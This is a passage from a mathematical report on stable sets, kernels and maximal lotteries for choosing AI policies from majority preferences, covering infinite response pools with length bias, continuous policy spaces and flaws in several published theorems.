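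The fallbacks for finite pools also fail. Indirect dominance is the same as dominance here, because a chain of increasingly long responses ends in one longer than the first. A generalised stable set would therefore be a stable set, and none exists. The Schwartz set is empty because there is no top component. There is no Smith set because the responses of at least 100 tokens beat all the others, as do those of at least 101 tokens, and so on, so no such set is the smallest. The uncovered set is empty because each response is covered by the next longer one.

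Randomising over response lengths doesn't help, because any policy that does so gives very long responses only rarely. If it reaches N tokens less than 1 per cent of the time, a rival that always gives N tokens beats it more than 99 per cent of the time. A large enough N brings the policy's win rate as close to zero as we like, so no policy is a maximal lottery or even close to one.

The mixtures have no stable set either. Suppose S were a stable set under bare majority. Choose a member p of S whose shortest possible response is no longer than any other member's, and let c be the probability that p gives that response. Then choose N large enough that the probability of p giving a response of at least N tokens is below c/3.

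- The policy that always gives N tokens beats p, so it is not in S, and some member q must dominate it. To do so, q must give fewer than N tokens less than half the time.
- q beats p whenever q reaches N tokens and p does not. This has a probability above ½(1 − c/3), which is ½ − c/6.
- q can lose to p in two ways. Either q falls short of N tokens and p gives something longer than its own shortest response, which has a probability below ½(1 − c), or p reaches N tokens, which has a probability below c/3. Together these come to less than ½ − c/6.

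So q dominates p, although both are in S, and S is not stable after all.

### Limits on length

A token limit makes the pool finite. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the 1,000-token response dominates all the others, so it forms the only stable set by itself. Raising the limit to 2,000 tokens changes the only stable set to the 2,000-token response, even though the annotators' preferences stay the same.

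The penalty that Nash learning uses to keep a policy close to a reference model has a similar effect. It gives a definite solution here, and if we ignore ties in length we can calculate it from the earlier formula. Half of the solution's responses are longer than a length that the reference model exceeds with probability

1/(1 + exp(1/(2τ))),

where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ = 0.1, the reference model exceeds that length once in about 149 responses. With τ = 0.05, it does so once in about 22,000. The developer's choice of τ and of the reference model determines how long the responses are, much as the token limit did.

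### How strongly people prefer length

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, use Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much users value length. When two responses have the same accuracy and formatting, one that is a standard deviation longer wins 60 per cent of the time for a user with average tastes. They measure length on a logarithmic scale, and judging by the spread of lengths in the data, one standard deviation is roughly a tripling. The preference for length is stronger for some kinds of prompt, and 9 per cent of users prefer shorter responses.

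If this pattern held at every length, otherwise equal responses would form Yablo's graph under bare majority. A supermajority threshold wouldn't solve the problem. The longer response's win rate would approach 91 per cent as the gap in length grew. At any threshold below that, a long enough response would dominate any given response. At higher thresholds no response would dominate another, and the stable set would be the whole pool.

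But this extrapolates far beyond the data, in which only a tenth of responses have more than about 1,700 tokens. The model also assumes that every tripling of length adds the same value. *Cheems (2025)*, a study of reward models for Chinese, gives some reason to doubt that assumption. Its human annotators slightly favoured the longer response when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. If the preference for length eventually reverses, the endless chain of better responses may stop.

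Length also matters less in some data. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. After they adjusted for formatting, vocabulary and readability, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3 per cent, enough to move an even chance of winning to about 52 per cent. They add that longer answers may be more complete, so preferring them is not necessarily a bias.

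A longer response can beat a better one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality. The better document was almost always longer, and in one set of 300 comparisons it won 70.3 per cent. When the researchers repeated those comparisons with a new version of the weaker document that was longer than the better one, the better document's win rate fell to 43.7 per cent. Some of this drop may be due to useful content in the new versions, and only 12 lawyers took part.

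People's requests also favour longer responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)*, 24 per cent of participants asked at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7 per cent asked for a shorter one.

AI judges can favour longer responses more than people do. *PRIMEAPE (2026)* found that AI judges picked the longer response in 68.7 per cent of the comparisons that human annotators rated as ties but the judges did not. The bias varied between judges, and two small models favoured length slightly less than the humans did.

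Real preferences therefore only partly resemble the example. Among responses of ordinary length, people usually prefer the longer one, but other qualities can outweigh length, and nobody has measured preferences at extreme lengths. A preference model fitted to ordinary responses may still extrapolate the preference for length without limit, which would recreate Yablo's graph even if people's preferences don't. A developer can check for this by asking annotators to compare some very long responses.

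### Richardson's theorem in infinite pools

A finite pool with no odd cycles has a stable set. For infinite pools, Richardson's theorem needs one more condition, which Walicki (2019) states in *Kernels of digraphs with finitely many ends*. Either every point in the graph must have finitely many outgoing arrows, or the graph must have no rays, which are infinite paths that follow the arrows and never repeat a point.

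Walicki's arrows run from the beaten candidate to the winner. In terms of preferences, a pool without odd cycles has a stable set if at least one of these is true:

- Each candidate is dominated by only finitely many others.
- There is no infinite upward chain, in which each candidate loses to the next.

The longer-is-better preference fails both conditions. If annotators always prefer the shorter response, both conditions hold, and the only stable set contains just the one-token response. Each response then dominates infinitely many others, but this doesn't prevent a stable set from existing.

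The first condition works because each candidate's membership depends on only finitely many others. For any finite batch of candidates, the finite theorem provides a choice of members that satisfies all their conditions. The compactness theorem of logic extends this to the whole pool. In Yablo's graph, we can also satisfy the conditions for any finite batch. For the first 100 responses, for example, we can include the 101st and leave those 100 out. But each response's condition involves infinitely many others, so the compactness argument doesn't apply.

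An infinite upward chain does not by itself rule out a stable set. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another when it is exactly one token longer, and are otherwise indifferent. There are then two stable sets, the responses with even lengths and those with odd lengths.

Walicki also notes that no algorithm can decide for every infinite pool whether a stable set exists, even if a computer can determine the winner of any given pair.

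### Conflicting parity

A variant of Yablo's graph has a stable set even though it fails both of Richardson's extra conditions. In this variant, the longer response wins only when their lengths differ by an odd number, and all other pairs tie. Each response still loses to infinitely many others, and there is still an endless upward chain. But the even-length responses tie with one another, and each odd-length response loses to the next even-length one, so the even-length responses form a stable set. The odd-length responses form one too. No real annotator would have these preferences, but they help show what goes wrong in the original graph.

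In the original graph, the one-token response loses to the three-token response both directly, in one step, and through the two-token response, in two steps. In the variant, the chains between any two given responses either all have an odd number of steps or all have an even number, so we can divide the responses into two alternating groups.

In November 2026, Sjur Dyrkolbotn, Michał Walicki and Claude Fable 5.2, a language model made by Anthropic, turned this observation into a general theorem in *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect*. They developed the results in several hours of interaction, with Claude doing most of the formalisation under guidance. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, has verified the theorem.

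The theorem uses three ideas, here in terms of preferences:

- A **fan** from a candidate to a ray is an infinite collection of upward chains that start at the candidate, end on the ray and have only their starting point in common.
- A fan is **mixed** if its chains conflict in parity infinitely often. To check this, number the candidates on the ray in order, and add each chain's number of steps to the number of the candidate where it ends. The total must be even for infinitely many chains and odd for infinitely many others.
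- An **end** is a group of rays that keep leading to one another. Two rays belong to the same end if infinitely many separate chains lead from the first to the second, and infinitely many lead back.

In Yablo's graph, the one-token response loses directly to every longer response. If we add the number of steps in a chain to the length of its final response, the one-step chain to the 10-token response has a total of 11, and the one to the 11-token response has a total of 12. Odd and even totals both occur infinitely often, so the fan is mixed. In the variant, the one-token response loses directly only to responses of even length, so its one-step chains all have odd totals. Its longer chains also have odd totals, so there is no mixed fan.

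The theorem covers pools with no odd cycles and at most countably many ends (we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never stops). If no ray in such a pool contains infinitely many candidates with a mixed fan to that ray, then the pool has a stable set, and so does every smaller pool we get by deleting candidates.

Walicki conjectured in 2019 that a stable set exists whenever there are no odd cycles and no ray contains infinitely many candidates that have a fan to it, whether mixed or not. He proved this when there are finitely many ends. The new theorem extends his result to countably many ends and also covers cases like the variant, where every fan is harmless.

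The proof assumes that a pool meets the parity condition but has no stable set, and shows that its ends cannot fit on a list:

1. Consider parts of the pool whose members lose to only finitely many candidates outside the part. If every candidate belonged to such a part, and each part and all its smaller pools had stable sets, we could combine these into a stable set for the whole pool. So some candidates belong to no such part. The proof finds a ray that passes through infinitely many of them.
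2. By the parity condition, some candidate q of this kind on the ray has no mixed fan to it. We can then remove a finite set of candidates, called a gate, so that all remaining chains from q to the far part of the ray agree in parity.
3. The candidates that q can still reach fall into two groups. Those that lead on to the far part of the ray divide into two alternating halves, as in the variant, so they cause no trouble. The trouble must lie among the others, which contain a new ray from a different end.
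4. We can repeat this for each end on the list and join pieces of the rays into one new ray. Its end differs from every end on the list, so the list was incomplete.

The case of uncountably many ends remains open, and it can arise with ordinary text. Suppose a response loses only to the responses that add one more token to it. Although there are only countably many finite texts, a text can be extended forever in uncountably many ways, and each gives a different end. Richardson's theorem settles this example because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many next tokens, but it would not settle a similar pool in which some responses lose to infinitely many others.

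The parity condition is sufficient but not necessary for a stable set to exist. If we add to Yablo's graph one concise answer that everyone prefers to all the others, that answer alone is a stable set. The pool still fails the parity condition, because without the concise answer it would have no stable set.

### Infinite pools without a quasi-kernel

Every finite pool has a quasi-kernel, which reaches each outsider in at most two steps of dominance. Erdős and Soukup show that this guarantee also fails for infinite tournaments. In their example, each integer beats every larger one, so a smaller integer beats any given choice. Their arrows run from winner to loser, the reverse of Walicki's. Longer-is-better fails in the same way, because a quasi-kernel could contain only one response, and no number of dominance steps leads from it to a longer one.

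A quasi-kernel may not exist even when chains connect every pair of responses. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response if it is at least two tokens longer, but prefer the shorter one if the difference is a single token. A one-token response then beats a two-token response, which beats a three-token response, which beats the one-token response. Chains lead from every response to every other, so any single response is a generalised stable set. But each step in a chain can add at most one token. Reaching a response that is 50 tokens longer therefore takes at least 50 steps, so no fixed number of steps, including the two that a quasi-kernel allows, is enough to reach every response.

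Erdős and Soukup prove that if some candidate in an infinite tournament reaches all the others within a fixed number of steps, then some candidate reaches them all within three. They also construct a tournament where three steps are enough but two are not.

Quasi-kernels do exist in infinite pools where each candidate loses to only finitely many others, even if there are odd cycles. They also exist if we can divide the pool into finitely many groups so that no candidate dominates another in its own group. For other pools, Erdős and Soukup conjecture that we can always split the candidates into two parts, one with a quasi-kernel and one with the reverse. The reverse is a group of mutually undominated candidates that every other candidate in that part beats, either directly or through one intermediate candidate. *On the Small Quasi-kernel conjecture* (Erdős, Győri et al., 2024) lists this as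 an open problem for countably infinite pools. Longer-is-better satisfies the conjecture trivially, because every other response beats the shortest one, but that only identifies the worst response.

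## Continuous policy spaces

Unlike the responses in the previous section, the policies of a neural network cannot be numbered one by one, because its parameters vary continuously and a tiny change to one of them gives a slightly different policy.

Continuous policy spaces are easier to handle under two standard assumptions, that the space is compact and that win rates are continuous. A space is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. If each policy is described by a finite list of parameters, this means the set of allowed parameter values is closed and bounded. Win rates are continuous if a small change to either policy changes the win rate between them only slightly. A trained network can violate either assumption, and a stable set can fail to exist even when both hold.

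### A best policy that no parameter reaches

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the better one has a win rate of 0.7 against the other. A policy with one parameter θ gives the better response with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)).

This is the usual softmax formula for two options. It can produce any p strictly between 0 and 1, but never 0 or 1 exactly. The win rate of policy p against policy p′ is

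½ + 0.2(p − p′),

so under bare majority the policy with the higher p always wins. No policy is best, because we can always raise θ a little further. There is no stable set either, for the same reason as when annotators always prefer the longer response. If we add the limit policy p = 1, it dominates all the others and forms the only stable set by itself.

The same problem arises in ordinary reward maximisation. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that with softmax policies the loss usually has no minimum, and training approaches the optimum only as some parameters tend to infinity. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) studies several training methods for this setting, including one with a penalty that keeps the parameters from growing too large. The penalty in Nash learning has a similar effect. If the reference model gives each response half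 the time, then by the earlier formula the equilibrium is at θ = 0.2/τ, where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ = 0.05, θ is 4 and p is about 0.98.

The missing policy hardly matters in practice, since p = 1 would beat p = 0.99 with a win rate of only 0.502. A threshold slightly above one half also solves the problem. At 0.51, p dominates p′ only if p exceeds p′ by more than 0.05, and the policies with p from 0.95 up to but not including 1 form a stable set.

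Adding the limit is harder when the network cannot represent it. *Best k-layer neural network approximations* (2019) gives an example of a two-layer network and six data points for which no weights achieve the best fit. The network can come as close as we like to the target outputs, but only if some weights grow without bound. *Nonclosedness of Sets of Neural Networks in Sobolev Spaces* (2020) suggests that missing limits may explain why weights sometimes keep growing during training.

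### Bounded parameters

Bounding the parameters removes the problem. According to the same paper, the functions that a network of fixed size can compute form a compact set if all its weights and biases stay below a common bound. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) shows that if only the weights are bounded, the set is still closed but need not be compact.

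Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters at every training step, can supply the bound. Suppose each step adds an update of size at most b times the learning rate, and subtracts λ times the learning rate times the current parameters. Once the parameters reach size b/λ, the shrinkage is at least as large as the update, so they can't grow further. *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) proves a general result of this kind. For Muon, an optimiser whose updates have size at most 1 in a suitable norm, the bound is 1/λ.

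*Implicit Bias of AdamW* (Xie and Li, 2024) proves a related result for AdamW, a widely used optimiser for language models. If training converges, every parameter ends up no larger than 1/λ in absolute value. The theorem assumes that each step uses all the training data, but developers train language models on small batches.

In the one-parameter example, if AdamW converges, it converges to θ = 1/λ. This gives p = 0.99995 with λ = 0.1, but only p = 0.73 with λ = 1. If the pool contains only the policies within the bound, the policy at the upper limit forms the only stable set. The developer's choice of λ therefore determines which policy is chosen, much as a token limit did for response length. If the developer exempts biases from weight decay, this bound doesn't apply to them.

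Continuity is easier to satisfy, because a network's output probabilities vary continuously with its parameters. If there are finitely many possible responses, the win rate is a weighted sum of products of those probabilities, so it varies continuously too. Continuity can fail if the network always outputs its most likely token, because a tiny change in the parameters can then change the whole response and make the win rate jump.

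### Richardson's theorem on a continuum

Richardson's theorem covers an infinite pool without odd cycles if each candidate loses to only finitely many others. This condition almost always fails when win rates are continuous. If x dominates y, its win rate against y is strictly above the threshold, so every policy close enough to x also dominates y. Unless x is isolated, with no other policies nearby, y therefore loses to infinitely many policies.

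The theorem's other condition, that there is no infinite upward chain, can still hold. In the one-parameter example it fails under bare majority, because p can rise forever in smaller and smaller steps. But at a threshold of 0.51, each step raises p by more than 0.05, so no chain has more than 19 steps and the theorem applies.

The newer theorem in *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* allows any number of candidates but only countably many ends. Under bare majority, the one-parameter example has uncountably many ends. Its upward chains can converge to any value of p above zero, and two chains with different limits belong to different ends because dominance never leads back from the chain with the higher limit to the one with the lower limit. The example also fails the parity condition, since any infinite increasing sequence of values of p forms a copy of Yablo's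 graph.

If win rates can jump between nearby policies, each policy may lose to only finitely many others. Richardson's theorem can then guarantee a stable set that nobody could use. Suppose the policies form a circle of length 1, and each loses only to the policy a distance r clockwise from it, where r is irrational. Steps of length r never return to their starting point, so there are no cycles and a stable set S exists. A policy belongs to S exactly when the policy a distance r clockwise from it does not.

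Rotating S by r therefore turns it into its complement, so if S has a total length, that length must be ½. Rotating S by 2r leaves it unchanged. By a standard result, a set unchanged by such an irrational rotation has length 0 or 1, if it has a length. So S has no length, and we can't say what share of the policies belongs to it. The proof that S exists requires choosing a starting point on each of uncountably many separate chains, with no rule for doing so. *Borel Kernels in Borel Directed Graphs* (2025) mentions a similar failure in a graph built from infinite two-dimensional grids of zeros and ones.

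### A circle of policies

Even a compact policy space with continuous win rates may have no stable set. The counterexample in this subsection is original to this report.

Suppose an image generator can draw a logo in any hue. The hues form a circle, which we give a length of 1. Each policy always uses one hue, and it beats every policy less than a distance α ahead of it, where α is at most ½. A policy at distance d ahead loses with a win rate of

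½ + 0.1 sin(πd/α) for d between 0 and α,

in favour of the policy behind it. Policies at least α apart in both directions tie. These win rates are continuous, the circle is compact, and the threshold is one half.

A stable set exists exactly when 1/α is a whole number:

- Internal stability requires any two members to be at least α apart, so there are only finitely many members.
- External stability requires neighbouring members to be no more than α apart. If a gap were longer, the policy exactly α ahead of the first member would lose to no member.

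All the gaps must therefore equal α, and a whole number of them must fit round the circle. Any three equally spaced policies form a stable set when α = 1/3, but there is no stable set when α = 0.4.

Odd cycles exist in both cases, since five steps of length 0.2 go once around the circle. The existence of a stable set depends on whether the gaps fit exactly around the circle, so a tiny change in α can create stable sets or eliminate all of them.

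### Testing a finite sample

A developer can't compare every policy on a continuum, and might instead train a few, compare them and run a solver. Here is what the solver would find for evenly spaced samples with α = 0.4:

| Policies in the sample | Policies that each one beats | Stable sets |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | pairs of opposite policies |
| 5 | 1 | none |
| 6 | 2 | pairs of opposite policies |
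| 7 | 2 | none |
| 8 | 3 | pairs of opposite policies |
| 9 | 3 | none |
| 10 | 3 | none |
| 100 | 39 | none |

Every larger sample also has no stable set. One member can't beat every other policy, and three members would need gaps of at least 0.4, which don't fit around the circle. With two members, the gaps must be equal, so the members are opposite each other. In a sample of n policies, the last policy before the opposite member is at a distance of ½ − 1/n. A member can beat that policy only if this distance is less than 0.4, which requires n to be below 10.

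Random samples are just as misleading. The average number of stable sets is about 1.4 in a random sample of 12 policies and about 0.005 in a random sample of 50. So a developer who tests a dozen policies could easily find a stable set even though the full space has none.

A sample can also lack a stable set when the full policy space has one. With α = 1/3, the full circle has stable sets, and so does an evenly spaced sample of 99 policies, but an evenly spaced sample of 100 does not. A large random sample almost never has one. Computers store parameters with limited precision, so a network has only finitely many policies, but treating the space as finite doesn't help, because whether the generator has a stable set would then depend on whether the number of hues it can represent is divisible by three.

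A better check is to compare the proposed set with policies outside the sample. With α = 0.4, two opposite policies from the sample of eight leave a fifth of the circle undominated. Ten new policies chosen at random would include at least one from that fifth 89 per cent of the time. Finding one would show that the set is not stable in the full space, but finding none would not prove that the set is stable.

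### What compactness guarantees

A w-stable set always exists when the policy space is compact and win rates are continuous, provided that one policy dominates another only if its win rate is strictly above the threshold. If an outside policy indirectly dominates a member of this fallback set, that member also indirectly dominates the outside policy.

If some policy is undominated, it forms a w-stable set by itself. Suppose instead that every policy is dominated. The proof then has three steps:

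1. For each policy y, the policies that y dominates form an open set, because a small enough change to any of them leaves y's win rate above the threshold. Since every policy is dominated, these open sets cover the whole space. By compactness, finitely many of them do. So there is a finite group of policies such that every policy in the space loses directly to some member of the group.
2. Because the group is finite, we can choose a member m that indirectly dominates every other member that indirectly dominates it.
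3. Let z be any policy that indirectly dominates m. Some member g of the group dominates z, so g indirectly dominates m. By the choice of m, m indirectly dominates g, and therefore z as well. So {m} is a w-stable set.

Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2024) gave a similar argument. They assume only that, for each policy, the set of policies it indirectly dominates is open. Continuous win rates guarantee this.

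On the circle, this result does not rule out any policy. A chain of dominance leads from every hue to every other, so each policy is a w-stable set by itself.

The finite group from step 1 is more useful. With α = 0.4, three evenly spaced hues are enough, and for any given policy, at least one of the three beats it with a win rate of about 0.526 or more. A developer who shows users several responses could use such a group. However, compactness doesn't limit the group's size, which could be enormous for a large network.

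Andrikopoulos (2022) claims a stronger result in *A topological characterization of generalized stable sets*. He states that if the policy space is compact and each policy indirectly dominates an open set of policies, then every generalised stable set consists of exactly one policy from each top component, as in finite pools.

The theorem fails in a simple case. Take policies labelled 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, together with their limit, 0. Let 1/(n+1) beat 1/n for every n, by a margin that shrinks towards zero, and let all other pairs tie. This space is compact and the win rates are continuous. Policy 0 is the only undominated one and forms the only top component, so the theorem implies that {0} is a generalised stable set. But 0 dominates nothing, so {0} is not one. In fact, no generalised stable set exists, because under indirect dominance the other policies form Yablo's graph.

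The error is in assuming that the limit of a sequence of dominated policies is also dominated. In the example, the limit is 0, which nothing dominates.

The claim is correct if every policy is dominated. Every top component then contains a member of the finite group, because any member that dominates a policy in that component must also belong to it. Every policy outside the top components loses to some member of the group, and a chain of dominance leads from a top component to that member. So choosing one policy from each top component gives a finite generalised stable set.

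### Choosing the topology afterwards

A topology specifies which sets of policies count as open, and so which policies count as close to each other. For networks, the natural topology treats two policies as close when their output probabilities are close. Many theorems about stable sets state only that some compact topology exists, and it may be very different from the natural one.

In their main theorem, Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2024) prove that a w-stable set exists exactly when some compact topology meets a continuity condition. To construct such a topology from a w-stable set F, they call a set open if it is the whole space or contains no member of F. Any collection of open sets that covers the space must then include the whole space, since no other open set contains a member of F, so the topology is compact by construction.

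This proof is valid, but a developer would already need to know F to build the topology. The topology also treats each policy outside F as isolated, even if another policy gives almost identical responses. Only the other direction of the theorem helps us find out whether a w-stable set exists, and it requires a topology that we can check without knowing the answer.

In their 2025 paper, Andrikopoulos and Sampanis replace the continuity condition with one that is too weak. Their condition requires only that some open set contain x but not y whenever y is strictly above x in the indirect relation. Every pool satisfies this if we call a set open when it is empty or leaves out only finitely many policies. That topology is compact, because any non-empty open set covers all but finitely many policies. The theorem would therefore guarantee a w-stable set in every pool, but the longer-is-better pool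 has none, because each response loses to a longer one that it does not dominate even indirectly. The proof assumes that y dominates everything in the open set, when the condition only ensures that the set excludes y.

### The July 2026 theorem

*Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (Andrikopoulos and Sampanis, posted July 2026) addresses the question most directly, giving conditions under which the core is non-empty and stable. As of November 2026, the economics index IDEAS listed no revised version.

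The theorem assumes that dominance contains no cycles. It also makes two technical assumptions, one about monotonicity and one about how the pool divides into chains. The core is then supposed to be non-empty and stable exactly when some compact topology satisfies two conditions:

- The policies that any given policy dominates form an open set.
- Indirect dominance survives limits. If x₁, x₂, … converges to x and y₁, y₂, … converges to y, and each xₙ either equals yₙ or indirectly dominates it, then x either equals y or indirectly dominates it.

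Cyclic preferences motivate the paper, but its first assumption excludes them. The theorem also concerns only the core, whereas a stable set can exist when the core is empty or is not itself a stable set.

The monotonicity assumption has a more serious problem. The assumption uses the completion of the order given by indirect dominance, which adds any missing upper and lower bounds. An element u of the completion is "way below" z if any collection that builds up to z or beyond already contains something at or above u. The assumption is that if x beats z and u is way below z, then x also beats every policy at or above u. The intended interpretation is that u is a coarse description of z. If that description is enough to establish that x is better, x should also beat anything else that fits it.

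But the completion always has a bottom element, which is way below every element, as the paper notes in a remark. If u is the bottom element, the assumption implies that any policy that beats something beats every policy, including itself. Since no policy can beat itself, the assumption holds only in pools where nothing beats anything, and a developer would not need the theorem as stated for those pools.

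Without the assumption, the theorem is false even for three policies. Suppose A dominates B, B dominates C, and A and C tie. There are no cycles, and the policies form a single chain, so the assumption about chains holds. Any finite pool is compact and satisfies both topological conditions if each policy is an open set by itself. Yet the core is {A}, which does not dominate C, and the only stable set is {A, C}.

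An infinite example shows another gap in the proof. Take the policies 0, 1, ½, ⅓ and so on again, with 1/(n+1) beating 1/n, but now let 0 also beat 1/n whenever n is even. The space is compact under the usual distance. Each policy other than 0 is isolated and nothing beats 0, so the policies that any given policy beats form an open set. Indirect dominance is also preserved under limits, because it now ranks lower numbers above higher ones.

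The core is {0}, but 0 does not beat 1, ⅓, ⅕ or any other policy with an odd denominator. The only stable set consists of 0 and all of these policies. At one point the proof takes a sequence of policies and a second sequence whose members dominate them, and assumes the two sequences have different limits, but in this example ⅓, ⅕, … and ¼, ⅙, … both converge to 0.

The 2025 paper by Andrikopoulos and Sampanis states a similar equivalence for acyclic relations without assuming monotonicity. Both examples contradict that equivalence.

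The theorem can be recovered by assuming that dominance is transitive and preserved in limits, and that the policy space is compact. The core is then stable. To prove this, suppose y is a dominated policy, and consider any chain of policies leading upwards from it. Because the space is compact, some policy is at or above every policy in the chain, so Zorn's lemma gives an undominated policy m above y. By transitivity, m dominates y directly. But majority preferences are often not transitive, and when they are, choosing a policy is usually easy.

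### Mixtures of infinitely many policies

Compactness is more helpful once we allow randomisation. If the space is compact and win rates are continuous, some mixture of its policies is a maximal lottery, which no other mixture beats under bare majority. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that, for any finite set of rival policies, some mixture has a win rate of at least one half against each of them. The space of all mixtures is also compact, under a suitable notion of closeness, and the mixtures with a win rate of at least one half against a given rival form a closed set. Since any finite number of these closed sets have a mixture in common, compactness implies that they all do, and that mixture is a maximal lottery.

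The derivation of stable sets for mixtures of a finite pool does not carry over to continuous policy spaces. It requires a maximal lottery p in the interior of the space of mixtures, so that a small move from p in any direction, or in the opposite direction, stays within the space.

With infinitely many policies, p may have no such room. On the circle of hues, the uniform mixture is a maximal lottery, since by symmetry it ties with every policy. It gives each hue a probability of zero. We can move towards a single hue by raising its probability, but we can't move away from it, because its probability would become negative.

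A similar problem arises when the policies form an infinite list. Suppose a mixture p gives them probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, while the probabilities in another mixture q shrink much more slowly. Moving from p directly away from q means subtracting a small multiple of q. However small the multiple, far enough down the list it exceeds p's probability, which would leave a negative probability. In both cases p is not an interior point, so the argument for external stability fails.

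A stable set of mixtures may still exist, as it does on the circle for every α, including 0.4. The construction is again worked out here. Two hues are mirror images if they are equally far from a chosen point on the circle, on opposite sides of it. A mirror pair is a mixture that picks a hue or its mirror image with equal probability. S is the set of all mixtures that tie with every mirror pair.

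The mirror pairs belong to S. Reflecting the circle reverses which policy beats which but leaves each mirror pair unchanged, so the margin between any two mirror pairs equals its own negative and must be zero.

- External stability: a mixture q outside S fails to tie with some mirror pair. Choosing a mirror pair at random gives the uniform mixture, which ties with q, so the margins of the pairs over q average zero. Since they are not all zero, at least one is positive, and that pair dominates q.
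- Internal stability: we can split each member of S into a symmetric part, which reflection leaves unchanged, and a remainder, whose sign it reverses. The margin between two symmetric parts is zero by the reflection argument, and so is the margin between two remainders. The margin between a symmetric part and a remainder is also zero, because each member of S ties with every mirror pair and therefore with every symmetric mixture. So any two members tie.

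This argument relies on the symmetry of the circle, so it doesn't settle whether every compact space has a stable set of mixtures.

A developer can avoid the difficulty by choosing finitely many policies and allowing only mixtures of them. The earlier derivation then applies in full, and stable sets exist under bare majority. But their external stability covers only mixtures of the chosen policies. A member may beat an outsider by a tiny margin, and a slightly different policy in the full space could reverse the result.

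The maximal lottery of the finite pool transfers better to the full space. Suppose every policy in the full space has a substitute in the pool, such that swapping one for the other changes no win rate by more than ε. The lottery has a win rate of at least ½ against the substitute, so at least ½ − ε against the original policy. If the space is compact and win rates are continuous, then for every ε above zero, some finite pool contains such substitutes.

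On the circle with α = 0.4, a lottery over 50 evenly spaced hues has a win rate of at least 0.492 against every hue. These 50 hues have no stable set unless we allow mixtures.

The drawback is that the pool must be very large. If a network has k parameters and the pool needs ten values of each, the pool contains 10ᵏ policies. No developer could train or compare that many for a language model with billions of parameters, so the guarantee extends only to rivals that closely resemble a policy in the pool.
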